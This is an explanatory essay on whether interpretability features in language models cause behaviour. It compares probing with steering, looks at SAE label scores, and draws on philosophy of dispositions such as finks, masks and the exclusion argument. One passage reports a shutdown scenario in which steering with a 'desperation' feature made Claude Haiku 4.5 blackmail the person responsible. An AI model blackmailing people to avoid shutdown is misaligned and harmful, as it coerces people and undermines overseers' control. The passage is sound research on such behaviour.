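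Steering along a direction that reads a property perfectly can leave the output unchanged, even when the output depends on that property. Suppose a state has two units, s + n and n, where s is the property of interest and n is unrelated variation. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives s exactly, so the direction (1, −1) is a perfect probe. Suppose also that the output is the sum of the two units, s + 2n. Steering along (1, −1) raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the output stays the same. The difference between the average states for s = +1 and s = −1 is (2, 0), and adding it to the state raises the output by 2.

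Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this conflict in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a range of directions from one formula:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two average states, Σ describes the variation within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for unrelated variation, as (1, −1) does in the example, while a very large λ gives the plain difference of averages. To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker chose steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

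In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction had 21–64% of the effect of steering with the difference of averages. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. A researcher who steers with a probe's direction may therefore get a weak result even when the same data could provide a better direction.

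Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most influence on the output. These "causal probes" improved a combined score for steering and fluency over ordinary probes by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, with two other models in between. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so the influential directions contained much the same information. The gain partly reflects how poorly ordinary probes steer, since the causal probes often did no better than a simple difference of averages. A model may also be able to respond to an influential direction without relying on it in ordinary runs.

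### What would show that a feature is unused

To show that a model does not use a feature, a researcher must first show that an edit changed the information. If the edit removes a direction, a newly trained probe should no longer be able to read the property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information unless the new probe fails. Jayabahu discounted one ablation result because the bit was still readable afterwards. If the edit changes a value instead, probes at later layers should detect the new value. This check exposed the problem in the robot experiment. Even complete removal at one layer may leave the output unchanged because other parts of the network compensate.

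The researcher also needs evidence that the test could have detected an effect. Liu's success with refusals is one example of such evidence. The margin of 2.5 points defines what counts as "no effect". *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares its edits with random directions of the same size, which helps separate the effect of a feature from general disruption. A convincing null result would cover several layers, positions and doses, and would test the difference of averages as well as the probe's own direction. It would also measure behaviour on a graded scale rather than just count flipped answers.

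The conclusion still applies only to the behaviour and inputs tested. A feature with no influence in one text may have some in another. Shafran and Geva calculated which direction would most promote a given concept in different texts, and in most of their models the directions for any two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The stage of training also matters. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) used probes and causal tests during training and found that representations became readable before they affected behaviour.

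## Features named after the behaviour they are meant to explain

The studies above started with a readable feature and looked for its effect on behaviour. Researchers can also start with the behaviour, for example by searching for a direction that makes a model refuse requests and calling it the refusal feature. The claim that the refusal feature makes the model refuse is then true by definition, because they would not have given that name to a direction without that effect.

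Molière made fun of explanations like this in his 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*. Examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it contains a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to put the senses to sleep, and the chorus cheers. The lines refer to a late medieval doctrine of qualities. Hutchison's *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies* studies the objections that Molière's contemporaries had to that doctrine.

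### The analyticity argument

Some philosophers have drawn a serious conclusion from the joke, namely that properties like the dormitive virtue cause nothing. A sentence is analytic if the meanings of its words make it true, as with "bachelors are unmarried". The analyticity argument runs as follows:

1. By definition, a substance has a dormitive virtue only if it would put people who take it to sleep.
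2. So if someone takes such a substance and nothing interferes, the definition alone entails that they fall asleep.
3. Entailment is not causation. Causes bring about their effects because of how the world works, whatever our words mean.
4. So the dormitive virtue does not cause sleep, and citing it does not explain sleep.

McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, discusses a more cautious version by the philosopher Ned Block. Block accepts that the dormitive virtue is relevant to sleep, but thinks the definition fully accounts for this relevance, leaving no reason to suppose a causal link as well. McKitrick replies that one source of relevance does not exclude another. At most, Block has removed a reason to believe in the causal link without giving a reason to deny it.

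The full argument fails at the step from 3 to 4. Entailment and causation can occur together, though they are different. Donald Davidson made this point in 1963, in a debate that Speaks (2004) summarises in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*. Davidson's opponents held that a person's reasons cannot cause their actions, because wanting to do something is logically connected with doing it. Davidson answered that causation relates events, however anyone describes them, while logical connections depend on the descriptions. Suppose that A caused B. We can then replace "A" with "the cause of B" and get "the cause of B caused B". This sentence is analytic, but A still caused B. Similarly, McKitrick points out that sunburn comes from the sun by definition, but the sun still burns skin.

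Davidson's reply means that "the dormitive virtue put the patient to sleep" can be a true causal statement. It even carries some information, since it implies that the patient did not fall asleep from exhaustion or because they expected to. But it doesn't identify the property of opium that is responsible, how that property works or when it would fail. Davidson himself accepted that solubility explains why something dissolves less well than a crystalline structure would, because only experiment could connect the structure with dissolving. (Whether a disposition does any causal work beyond that of its ground is a further dispute.)

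### Defining a name and fixing what it refers to

McKitrick attributes a stronger objection to Frank Jackson. It starts from David Hume's principle that causal links are contingent, which means that under other laws of nature a cause might not have had the effect it did. A dormitive virtue could not exist without a power to cause sleep, so Jackson would deny that it causes sleep. McKitrick doubts the principle because it is not obvious that negative charge could exist without repelling other negative charges.

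One example in this debate is the sentence "The lethal injection caused a death." If "the lethal injection" just refers to an injection of a particular substance, the sentence could have been false, because that substance might have been harmless under different laws of nature. The sentence still seems impossible to deny, because an injection that killed nobody would not be lethal.

A description can define a name or just fix what it refers to. If we define "dormitive virtue" as whatever makes a substance put people to sleep, then a dormitive virtue causes sleep by definition. If a chemist instead uses the phrase to name one compound in a sample of opium, it keeps referring to that compound whatever the compound turns out to do. The chemist may later find that it has no effect in small doses, or that a different compound caused the sleep.

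"Refusal feature" can mean whatever produces refusal in a model, or it can mean one recorded vector. Under the first definition, the feature might be a different direction in every model, and no experiment could show that it doesn't produce refusal. Under the second, an experiment could show this, because the vector might not produce refusal on a new prompt. Researchers usually have the vector, so they can use the name in the second sense, but the label alone doesn't show which sense they mean.

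One remedy is to give features what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls canonical names. A canonical name states the trigger and the manifestation, as in "the disposition to break in response to being struck", whereas a conventional name such as "fragile" does not. A feature's canonical name might be "the vector that, added at layer 14 with strength 8, raises the refusal rate on these 100 prompts". Such a name is clumsy, but it makes clear which effect is already part of the name and which results would be new.

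### Naming by inputs, by outputs and by search

Suppose a researcher reads the passages that most activate an SAE feature and labels the feature "green". The feature is active on those passages because they were selected that way. Other passages about green may not activate it, and passages about something else may activate it weakly. The label doesn't imply anything about the model's output, so "the green feature makes the model say 'green'" is a causal hypothesis that could be false.

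This independence weakens if the researcher sorts the inputs by how the model responded. A direction computed from refused and answered requests will tend to separate the two, although it may have no effect on refusal. By contrast, a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could have turned out to be unrelated to refusal.

Researchers also name features after the tokens they promote. The last matrix of a language model has a row u for each token, so adding α units of a direction d to the final state raises that token's score by α(u·d), ignoring the rescaling step. If "green" and its translations have the highest values of u·d, the researcher may call d a "say green" feature. Its direct effect on the score of "green" can be calculated from u·d, but if the feature is in a middle layer, later layers also respond to it and may cancel that effect. The feature may also be inactive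 when the model says "green". In the three-unit network, where y = 2b + 4c, someone naming units by their outputs would pick out c because it has the largest weight, but c is 0 on every natural input and so contributes nothing to y on those inputs.

A third approach is to test many candidates and keep whichever produces the behaviour, or to train a direction to produce it, as DAS does. This selection guarantees the effect only for the edit and prompts used in the search. Finding a candidate that works is informative, but how informative depends on how many the researcher tried. Suppose 1,000 features have no real effect, but their measured effects vary independently by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest measured effect will exceed 3 points about three times in four. On new prompts, that feature's average effect would be zero. Even a real effect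 would not show whether the model uses the feature in ordinary runs or what the feature represents. A direction that triggers refusals might represent harmfulness, or only the opening words of an apology.

### How well labels track features

Researchers can score an input-based label by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a good score requires the model to have learned anything. They trained SAEs on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised parameters. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a Llama model describe each one. They then gave the Llama model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those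 tokens.

In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, though the trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the input no longer identified the token.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text itself. Suppose an input vector is a weighted sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the possible directions and z holds their weights, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so Wx is still a weighted sum of a few directions, which an SAE may be able to find.

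The labels in the randomised models may be correct, for example when a feature responds to one word and is described that way. Features in these models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. But a randomised model has no learned behaviour to explain, so a high average label score is not evidence that features produce the behaviours they are named after.

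Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and in another they let each direction turn at most 37 degrees from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for their labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to edit the model precisely, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72, so even a causal test did not separate them.

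A turn of 37 degrees lets an SAE learn more than the word "random" suggests. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given target, but turning it 37 degrees towards the target raises the cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.6. However, the version with fixed directions also stayed competitive. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of these features and the best recovered 43%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

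Even an accurate label may not show which of two features affects the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary findings, describes two features, A and B, with similar "green" labels. Both were most active on passages about green, directly promoted tokens such as "green", and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing Feature A left it unchanged. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

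Anthropic then assembled 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
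|---|---|
| Most activating passages | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, guessing would put the right feature at position 3 on average. A score of 0.457 corresponds to an average position of 2.8, and 0.355 to 2.4. The standard sources of labels were therefore barely better than guessing, and information about later features helped only modestly. Anthropic chose the groups because their members looked alike, so labels may do better on a typical set of features. But researchers looking for the cause of a behaviour often have to choose between similar candidates.

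### Beliefs, goals and other traits

Anthropic applied the same method to several features that seemed to concern desperation. In the test scenario, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and finds material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. It normally refuses to take part. Steering with one feature made it blackmail the person, while steering with the others had no effect. The effective feature was connected to later features about acting on desperation, and the others to features about discussing it. Whether saying that the steered model blackmails because it is desperate adds anything to "this vector makes the model blackmail" depends on what it means for a model to be desperate.

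*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) distinguishes superficial accounts of a property from deep ones. A superficial account identifies the property with a pattern in what we can observe, and a deep account identifies it with whatever explains that pattern. The paper gives a superficial account of attitudes, in which believing, wanting or loving something is mainly having the dispositions that people regard as typical of that attitude, including dispositions to feel and think in certain ways. Personality traits are similar, since an extravert is someone who tends to do things like enjoy parties and talk a lot.

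Two imaginary cases support this view. In the first, a brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's head, but she would guess three feet if asked and would be surprised to hear the truth. Schwitzgebel thinks she does not believe the stored sentence. In the second, aliens prefer molybdenum to gold in everything they say, do and feel. They value molybdenum more whatever is inside them, even if it is balsa wood.

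On this account, "she talked all evening because she is an extravert" places one evening in a wider pattern. Anyone who means that extraversion is an inner cause must also claim that some internal state produces the pattern. Schwitzgebel takes no position on whether dispositions cause their manifestations, but he considers identifying an attitude with whatever underlies a person's current dispositions. The claim that one feature of a network plays this role is stronger still, because different internal states could produce different parts of the pattern. The pattern may also be incomplete. Schwitzgebel describes a manager, Alfred, who feels grateful to an old patron when the patron looks rumpled and resentful when he looks sleek. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and nobody should expect to find a single gratitude state inside him.

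Representationalists reply that a belief or desire is an internal state that stores some content and makes it available for reasoning and action. Because this state is distinct from the behaviour, it can cause the behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare theories of belief and desire in *AI Wellbeing* using language agents, programs that combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. One agent in a simulated town started with the written goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. A dispositionalist credits the agent with a desire because it behaves this way. A representationalist can point to the sentence that states the goal, which the program passes to the language model when it plans. Anyone can find this sentence without watching the agent, so deleting it and seeing whether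 the invitations stop would be a fair test of whether it causes them.

Representationalists must also say what makes a direction in a network represent desperation, because the direction itself doesn't show what it represents. If their only answer is that it produces desperate behaviour, their explanation of that behaviour is no better than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. Schwitzgebel adds that stored contents are hard to count. Someone who believes there are eight planets also seems to believe there are fewer than nine and more than four, and it is unclear which of these beliefs the mind stores separately.

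Even a superficial trait is more informative than a dormitive virtue, because it covers many kinds of behaviour. Davidson similarly argued that a desire, unlike solubility, is not defined by a single test, since it also appears in feelings and in actions other than the one it is supposed to explain. If a feature that triggers blackmail concerns desperation, it should also have effects in situations with no opportunity for blackmail.

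### Tests that can go against the name

A claim that a feature causes a behaviour needs support from results that the feature's name does not guarantee. A researcher can get such results by identifying the feature without using the behaviour. Marks and Tegmark, for example, computed their truth direction from true and false statements, without using the model's answers, so the direction could have turned out to have no effect on those answers. If the researcher instead found the feature by searching for one that affects the behaviour, someone who does not know its effect can label it from new passages.

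Another useful test is to vary the feature's strength, since "dormitive virtue" says nothing about the effect of half a dose. But a smooth response is weak evidence by itself, because small changes along any influential direction alter the scores roughly in proportion. A more demanding test compares the response with the feature's natural variation. In the three-unit network, y differs by 4 between x = +1 and x = −1. We can calculate how much of this difference each unit explains:

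| Unit | Change in y per unit of change | Natural difference | Difference in y explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| c | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A label based on inputs could have led us to a, and one based on outputs to c. Only b both varies naturally and affects the output. (The multiplication is exact here because y is a simple weighted sum, but in a large model it would be an approximation.)

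Researchers can test a label by using it to predict the model's behaviour in cases other than the examples it was based on. Feature A, the "green" feature that did not affect the answer about grass, was connected to later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in software. Anthropic predicted that it would affect the answer to a question about the hex value of green. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. This single successful prediction would be more convincing if suppressing Feature B left the hex code unchanged.

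Researchers can also trace the steps between a feature and the output. Feature B was connected to a later feature that promotes the word "green", which suggests that Feature B affects the answer about grass through that later feature. To test this, a researcher could suppress Feature B while holding the later feature at its normal value. If the answer still changed to "Red", Feature B must have affected it by another path. If the answer stayed "Green", the later feature would be a necessary step in that run. The later feature's label is itself based on the word it promotes, so its role needs the same checks.

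## Dispositions and the conditionals that describe them

A canonical name such as "the disposition to break in response to being struck" seems to come with its own test, which is to strike the thing and see whether it breaks. The test can give the wrong answer, because a thing can have the disposition and not break when struck, or break when struck without having the disposition. For this reason, most philosophers now reject the view, which many once held, that the name means only that the thing would break if it were struck.

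### The simple conditional analysis

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Its fragility is more mysterious than its size or shape because it concerns what the glass might do. Early 20th-century empiricists hoped to remove the mystery by defining all terms like "fragile" through observation and elementary logic. Under Rudolf Carnap's rule for "soluble", as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing that is put into water is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule does not determine whether a sugar lump that is never put into water is soluble.

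Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine turned instead to counterfactual conditionals, which concern what would happen under a condition that may never arise. The resulting definition is the simple conditional analysis:

*An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about.*

On this analysis, a dry sugar lump is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water. The corresponding definition of fragility implies that everything fragile would break if struck and that everything that would break if struck is fragile, but there are counterexamples to both claims.

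### Finks

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994. Suppose a wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a device that senses when a conductor touches a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, but until then it is dead. The device can also run in reverse and cut the power to a live wire on contact, so the wire is live but would not conduct if a conductor touched it.

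A defender of the simple analysis can object that if the reversed device takes a moment to act, some current flows first, so the conditional is true after all. If the device acts instantly, the objection continues, the case is so unlike ordinary causation that our intuitions about it count for little. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, answers that many manifestations take time. If the manifestation is enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone, then an ordinary fast circuit breaker does what the reversed device does, because it cuts the current before that happens.

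Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis differently. They hold that a dead wire attached to the device really is live, since it would conduct. Lewis replies to this kind of defence with the example of a sorcerer who is fond of one glass, internally identical to other fragile glasses from the same production line. The sorcerer leaves the glass alone but will cast a spell to toughen it the moment anything strikes it. If an object's dispositions depend only on the laws of nature and its intrinsic properties (those it has whatever its surroundings), this glass is as fragile as the others, although it would not break if struck. That principle is plausible for the fragility of a glass, but it does not hold for every disposition. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, accepts that a person's vulnerability can depend on external protection.

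### Antidotes and mimics

An antidote produces a different kind of counterexample. In *Antidotes all the way down?*, Bird (2004) explains that someone who swallows a poison may survive because an antidote has changed how their body reacts. The poison is unchanged and still poisonous. A fink removes the disposition's ground, the property that would join with the trigger to produce the manifestation, while an antidote leaves the ground alone and interferes with the other conditions that the manifestation needs. An antidote can therefore be in place long before the trigger, whereas a fink has to act before the manifestation is complete.

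Many philosophers call antidotes masks, and their usual example is a fragile glass in protective packing. Masks can be hard to distinguish from finks. Bird describes an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid whenever someone provokes him, his irascibility is finkish. If he bites his tongue, he remains irascible and only masks it.

In a mimicking case, the manifestation occurs without the disposition. Lewis imagines a Hater of Styrofoam who recognises the sound of a styrofoam dish being struck, then comes and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it does not seem fragile.

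| Case | Does it have the disposition? | Would the trigger bring the manifestation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead wire with electro-fink | No | Yes | The device supplies the ground on contact |
| Live wire with reversed electro-fink | Yes | No | The device removes the ground on contact |
| Poison with its antidote | Yes | No | The ground stays, but the antidote blocks its effect |
| Styrofoam dish near the Hater | No | Yes | A different process breaks the dish |

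If these verdicts are right, "it would break if struck" can be true of a thing that isn't fragile and false of a thing that is. The conditional is still good evidence of fragility, because most fragile things break when struck.

### Keeping the ground in place

Lewis tried to repair the analysis by adding the disposition's ground, which he called its causal basis. He assumed that every disposition has a causal basis and left open whether the two are identical. On this approach, a glass is fragile if it has some property B that can serve as a ground for breaking.

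B has to be intrinsic. Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist. If having such a brother could serve as a ground, we would credit Willie with a disposition that belongs to his brother.

The next step is to hold B in place during the test. The sorcerer's glass would not break if someone struck it, but it would break if someone struck it and it kept B for long enough. Both conditionals can be true because the second concerns a more far-fetched situation, in which the spell does not remove B. The reformed analysis uses the second conditional, so it correctly counts the glass as fragile.

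This is not yet enough. Suppose the sorcerer would make a tough glass fragile as soon as anything struck it. The glass would then break while keeping its colour, so its colour would pass as a ground for fragility. Lewis therefore requires the strike and B to cause the breaking together. But the tough glass might already have half of what it needs to break, and gain the other half only when something strikes it. The half it already has would be a cause of the breaking, although the glass is not yet fragile. To exclude this case, B must include everything about the object itself that the cause requires. The final version is roughly this:

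*An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause M, with no other intrinsic property of the object needed to complete the cause.*

The disposition's ground has to stay fixed while the rest of the object responds. If a glass's entire internal state were held fixed, the glass could not bend, vibrate or crack, so it would not break.

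A test of the whole object would miss a change in the ground of its disposition. Suppose a glass has one ground for fragility, B₁, and striking the glass would immediately replace B₁ with a different ground, B₂. The glass is fragile and would break if struck, so the simple analysis is correct in this case. But as Lewis points out, the breaking would not manifest the fragility that the glass has now, because B₁ would play no part in it.

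### Why masks and mimics are still a problem

Throughout the test, the glass in protective packing keeps the property that makes it fragile, yet it does not break, so the reformed analysis wrongly implies that it is not fragile. Lewis would describe the trigger more precisely, so that a poison, for example, is something that kills if a person swallows it without its antidote.

Bird objects that nobody could list every antidote, and that such a list would make the disposition less useful for explanation. Suppose we define a poison as whatever kills in the absence of any antidote to any poison. Someone takes dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, and then a cobra bites them. They die because dimercaprol does nothing against the venom. We want to explain the death by saying the venom is poisonous, but under this definition the trigger never occurred, because an antidote to some poison was present.

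The more precise trigger is also hard to reconcile with the argument about the sorcerer, in which Lewis relied on the principle that identical objects have the same dispositions. If the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, it lacks a disposition that an identical unpacked glass has.

Mimics are a problem because the ground can take part in the wrong process. The dish's structure helps to produce the sound, the sound brings the Hater, and the Hater breaks the dish. The strike and the structure therefore cause the breaking, so the reformed analysis counts the dish as disposed to break. Lewis suggests that "fragile" means disposed to break by a direct and standard process. He does not extend this requirement to all dispositions, because we call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections. He may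 be right about "fragile" and "lethal", but we must still decide for each disposition which routes to the manifestation count.

Busck Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, assesses a range of defences and concludes that none saves the reformed analysis, because some fail and the others threaten to make its additions redundant. For instance, a clause that excluded every kind of interference would also exclude finks, so the analysis would no longer need to require that the object keep the disposition's ground.

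### Standard conditions and other repairs

One such clause adds *under standard conditions* to the claim that a fragile thing would break if struck. If "standard" just means that nothing prevents the breaking, the claim is empty, so we need to say which conditions interfere. *Dispositions and normal conditions* argues that this approach is of doubtful use because it presupposes specific descriptions of the interfering factors. Appealing to ideal conditions instead is no better. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn reports the objection that even a sheet of paper would break under conditions ideal for its breaking.

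In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser changes the conditional instead. The revised conditional concerns what would happen if the ground, the trigger and the manifestation depended on one another only through the process in which the first two produce the third. This excludes a sorcerer who responds to the strike by removing the ground or coating the glass. An iron pot with a grenade attached would also break when struck, but only because the grenade would explode. Schlosser excludes this case by requiring the ground and trigger to produce the manifestation directly, without an "indirect and wayward" route. HIV makes this requirement hard to apply, because its route is also indirect and we would need a reason not to call it wayward.

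Other philosophers have given up the single conditional. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, replace it with a proportion, because even a fragile glass may survive one fall in a thousand. On their account, an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable share of the possible cases in which something strikes it. A packed glass still counts as fragile, because it is unpacked in many of those cases. The proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. But Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues that each case must be described completely. There are infinitely many such cases, and there is no agreed way to measure a share of them.

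*A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter and Fischer, 2019) uses causal models like Pearl's to treat a disposition as a cause-and-effect structure in which an intervention that brings about the trigger makes the manifestation more probable in certain circumstances. The same disposition can then support different conditionals in different circumstances. Probabilities can also describe the effect of a partial mask, which a yes-or-no conditional cannot express. In Turyn's example, bubble wrap lowers a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10%.

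### Can an object contain its own fink?

The sorcerer and the packing are outside the glass, but philosophers disagree about whether an object keeps a disposition when the interference comes from inside it. Handfield imagines that the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, so that its own structure would make it rubbery if anything struck it. He thinks this glass is probably not fragile, because we judge fragility by an object's overall internal state. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, rules, and finks*, use a similar argument about people who follow a rule imperfectly. If the sources of error are lasting and internal, they argue, we cannot say that those sources merely mask a straightforward disposition to follow the rule.

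*On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions* (Tugby 2016) defends internal finks with the example of a robot, Batfink. The robot carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it, but a built-in modulator disconnects the battery on contact. Anyone who denies that Batfink is disposed to electrocute people must say that it gains this disposition when someone removes the modulator. But removing the modulator adds nothing to the robot. Tugby argues that an absence cannot ground a disposition, so Batfink must have had the disposition all along. This step is disputable, because Lewis deliberately allowed absences to be part of a ground.

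Choi objects that such reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminium has the same kind of microstructure as metals that rust, but it forms a protective oxide layer, and it seems wrong to say that it is disposed to rust and masks the disposition itself. Tugby answers with a test that has two conditions. The object must have a part that we would ordinarily think gives it the disposition, and it must be possible to remove the interfering part without adding anything new. Batfink passes this test, but aluminium fails because the only way to stop it from forming the layer is to turn it into a different material. The test gives less guidance about unfamiliar objects because the first condition relies on what we ordinarily think.

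Another of Choi's examples is a flying bird, which is heavy enough to fall but stays in the air. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, replies that "disposed to fall" is incomplete until someone specifies the circumstances. The bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, and probably at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres, but not in the air where it normally flies. Opposite dispositions can also coexist in the same circumstances if neither has to manifest every time. In Kittle's example, a young footballer might count as disposed to carry the ball all the way if he succeeds on 30% of his runs, and as disposed to drop it if he drops it on 20%.

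It also matters which object has the disposition. Turyn distinguishes a glass in bubble wrap, whose fragility the wrap masks, from the package of glass and wrap, which isn't disposed to break. Similarly, Batfink's charged battery may be disposed to electrocute people even if the whole robot is not, so how the robot would respond to a touch does not settle what the battery is disposed to do.

These philosophers were not writing about experiments on neural networks, so the comparison is only an analogy. If a feature is active but later layers cancel its effect on the output, the case resembles a mask. If a researcher ablates a feature and another part of the network takes over its function, the case resembles the glass that swaps one ground for another, although here removing the ground is the test itself. If steering produces the behaviour by a route that the model does not use in ordinary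 runs, the case resembles a mimic.

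## The grounds of dispositions and what does the causing

A glass breaks because it is fragile, and also because the bonds between its molecules are weak. If the weak bonds and the blow were enough to break it, its fragility seems to have contributed nothing more. Several philosophers have concluded that dispositions never cause their manifestations. The same reasoning casts doubt on claims that features cause a model's behaviour, because a feature's value is calculated from activations that already seem sufficient for the output.

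### Three theses

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson gave a well-known argument for this conclusion in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982). It starts from their definition of a disposition's ground, or causal basis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as the property or complex of properties that, together with the trigger, forms a "causally operative sufficient condition" for the manifestation. If the disposition manifests only with some probability, the ground must be sufficient for that probability. The word "operative" excludes properties that guarantee the outcome without helping to produce it.

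For example, the three-unit network is disposed to output 2 when its input is +1. The ground of this disposition is the wiring that copies the input to b and then doubles it.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson defended three theses:

1. Every disposition has a ground.
2. A disposition is distinct from its ground.
3. A disposition does not cause its manifestation.

Their argument for the first thesis supposes that the world is deterministic, so a struck glass is determined either to break or not to break. If it is determined not to break, they say, it isn't fragile. If it is determined to break, something must be causally sufficient for the breaking, and the glass's contribution to that sufficient cause is the ground. They argue separately for worlds in which some events happen by chance.

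McKitrick finds several gaps in this argument. Determinism means that exactly similar situations develop in the same way, which does not entail that every event has a cause. Even if the breaking has a sufficient cause, that cause might lie entirely outside the glass, or the glass's contribution might be fragility itself. A glass wrapped in packing material is a further problem, because it seems fragile even though its situation determines that it will not break when struck. The thesis is easier to defend for a trained network, because the network's weights and input determine its output, and a researcher can read both.

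Prior, Pargetter and Jackson supported the second thesis by pointing out that different fragile things have different grounds. Some have an irregular atomic structure, and others have weak bonds between their molecules. If fragility were identical to each of these properties, they would be identical to each other, which they are not. Networks can differ in the same way. A network that computed y = 2a + 4c would give the same outputs on every natural input as the original network, which computes y = 2b + 4c, but its disposition would have a different ground.

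They also argued that a disposition is distinct from its ground even if everything with the disposition has the same ground. Saul Kripke had shown that if each of two names has a fixed referent across all possible situations, a true identity statement linking them is necessarily true. If "fragility" and "weak bonding" are names of this kind, and something could have been fragile without weak bonding, then the two names refer to different properties.

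McKitrick replies that even if a disposition's ground might have been something else, it does not follow that something could have the disposition and lack the property that actually grounds it. Anyone who assumes that it could has already assumed that the disposition and that property are different. Her reply matters most for a disposition with only one known ground. Fragility has more than one, since crystal and eggshell are both fragile but have different structures.

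### The exclusion argument

The third thesis depends on what McKitrick calls the "No Work" argument, often known as the exclusion argument:

1. Every disposition has a ground.
2. The ground is a different property from the disposition.
3. Given the trigger, the ground is sufficient for the manifestation.
4. If one set of properties is sufficient for an effect, no other property causes that effect.
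5. So a disposition does not cause its manifestation.

The third premise follows from the definition of a ground. The fourth, the exclusion principle, is the most disputed. Its defenders want to avoid saying that every manifestation has two sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets hit the victim at the same moment and either would have been fatal. Jaegwon Kim and others have used similar reasoning to argue that mental properties cause nothing if physical properties are sufficient for everything we do.

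If the conclusion is right, many scientific explanations that mention conductivity or volatility do not identify causes. The same could be true in fundamental physics, because mass and electric charge also seem to be dispositions. Jackson tried to limit this consequence by accepting that fragility is relevant to a breaking while denying that it produces the breaking.

### Four views of a disposition and its ground

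David Armstrong rejected the second premise. On his view, a disposition is by definition whatever property plays a certain causal role. Scientists discover that a particular microstructure plays the role, so the disposition is that microstructure and causes whatever the microstructure causes. Armstrong accepted that a different property might have played the role, which is why Kripke's point about names is a problem for him. He also needs to explain what fragile crystal and fragile eggshell have in common. His view has the further awkward consequence that electrical and thermal conductivity are the same disposition in metals, because they have the same ground there.

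A defender of identity could say that fragility is the property of having any one of its grounds. Lewis and Kim object that such a property is too miscellaneous to appear in causal laws. McKitrick thinks this depends on the disposition. Opiates have different chemical structures, but they form a natural group because they all bind to the same receptors in the brain. Provocativeness is less promising, since one animal might react aggressively to a colour, a smell or a way of moving.

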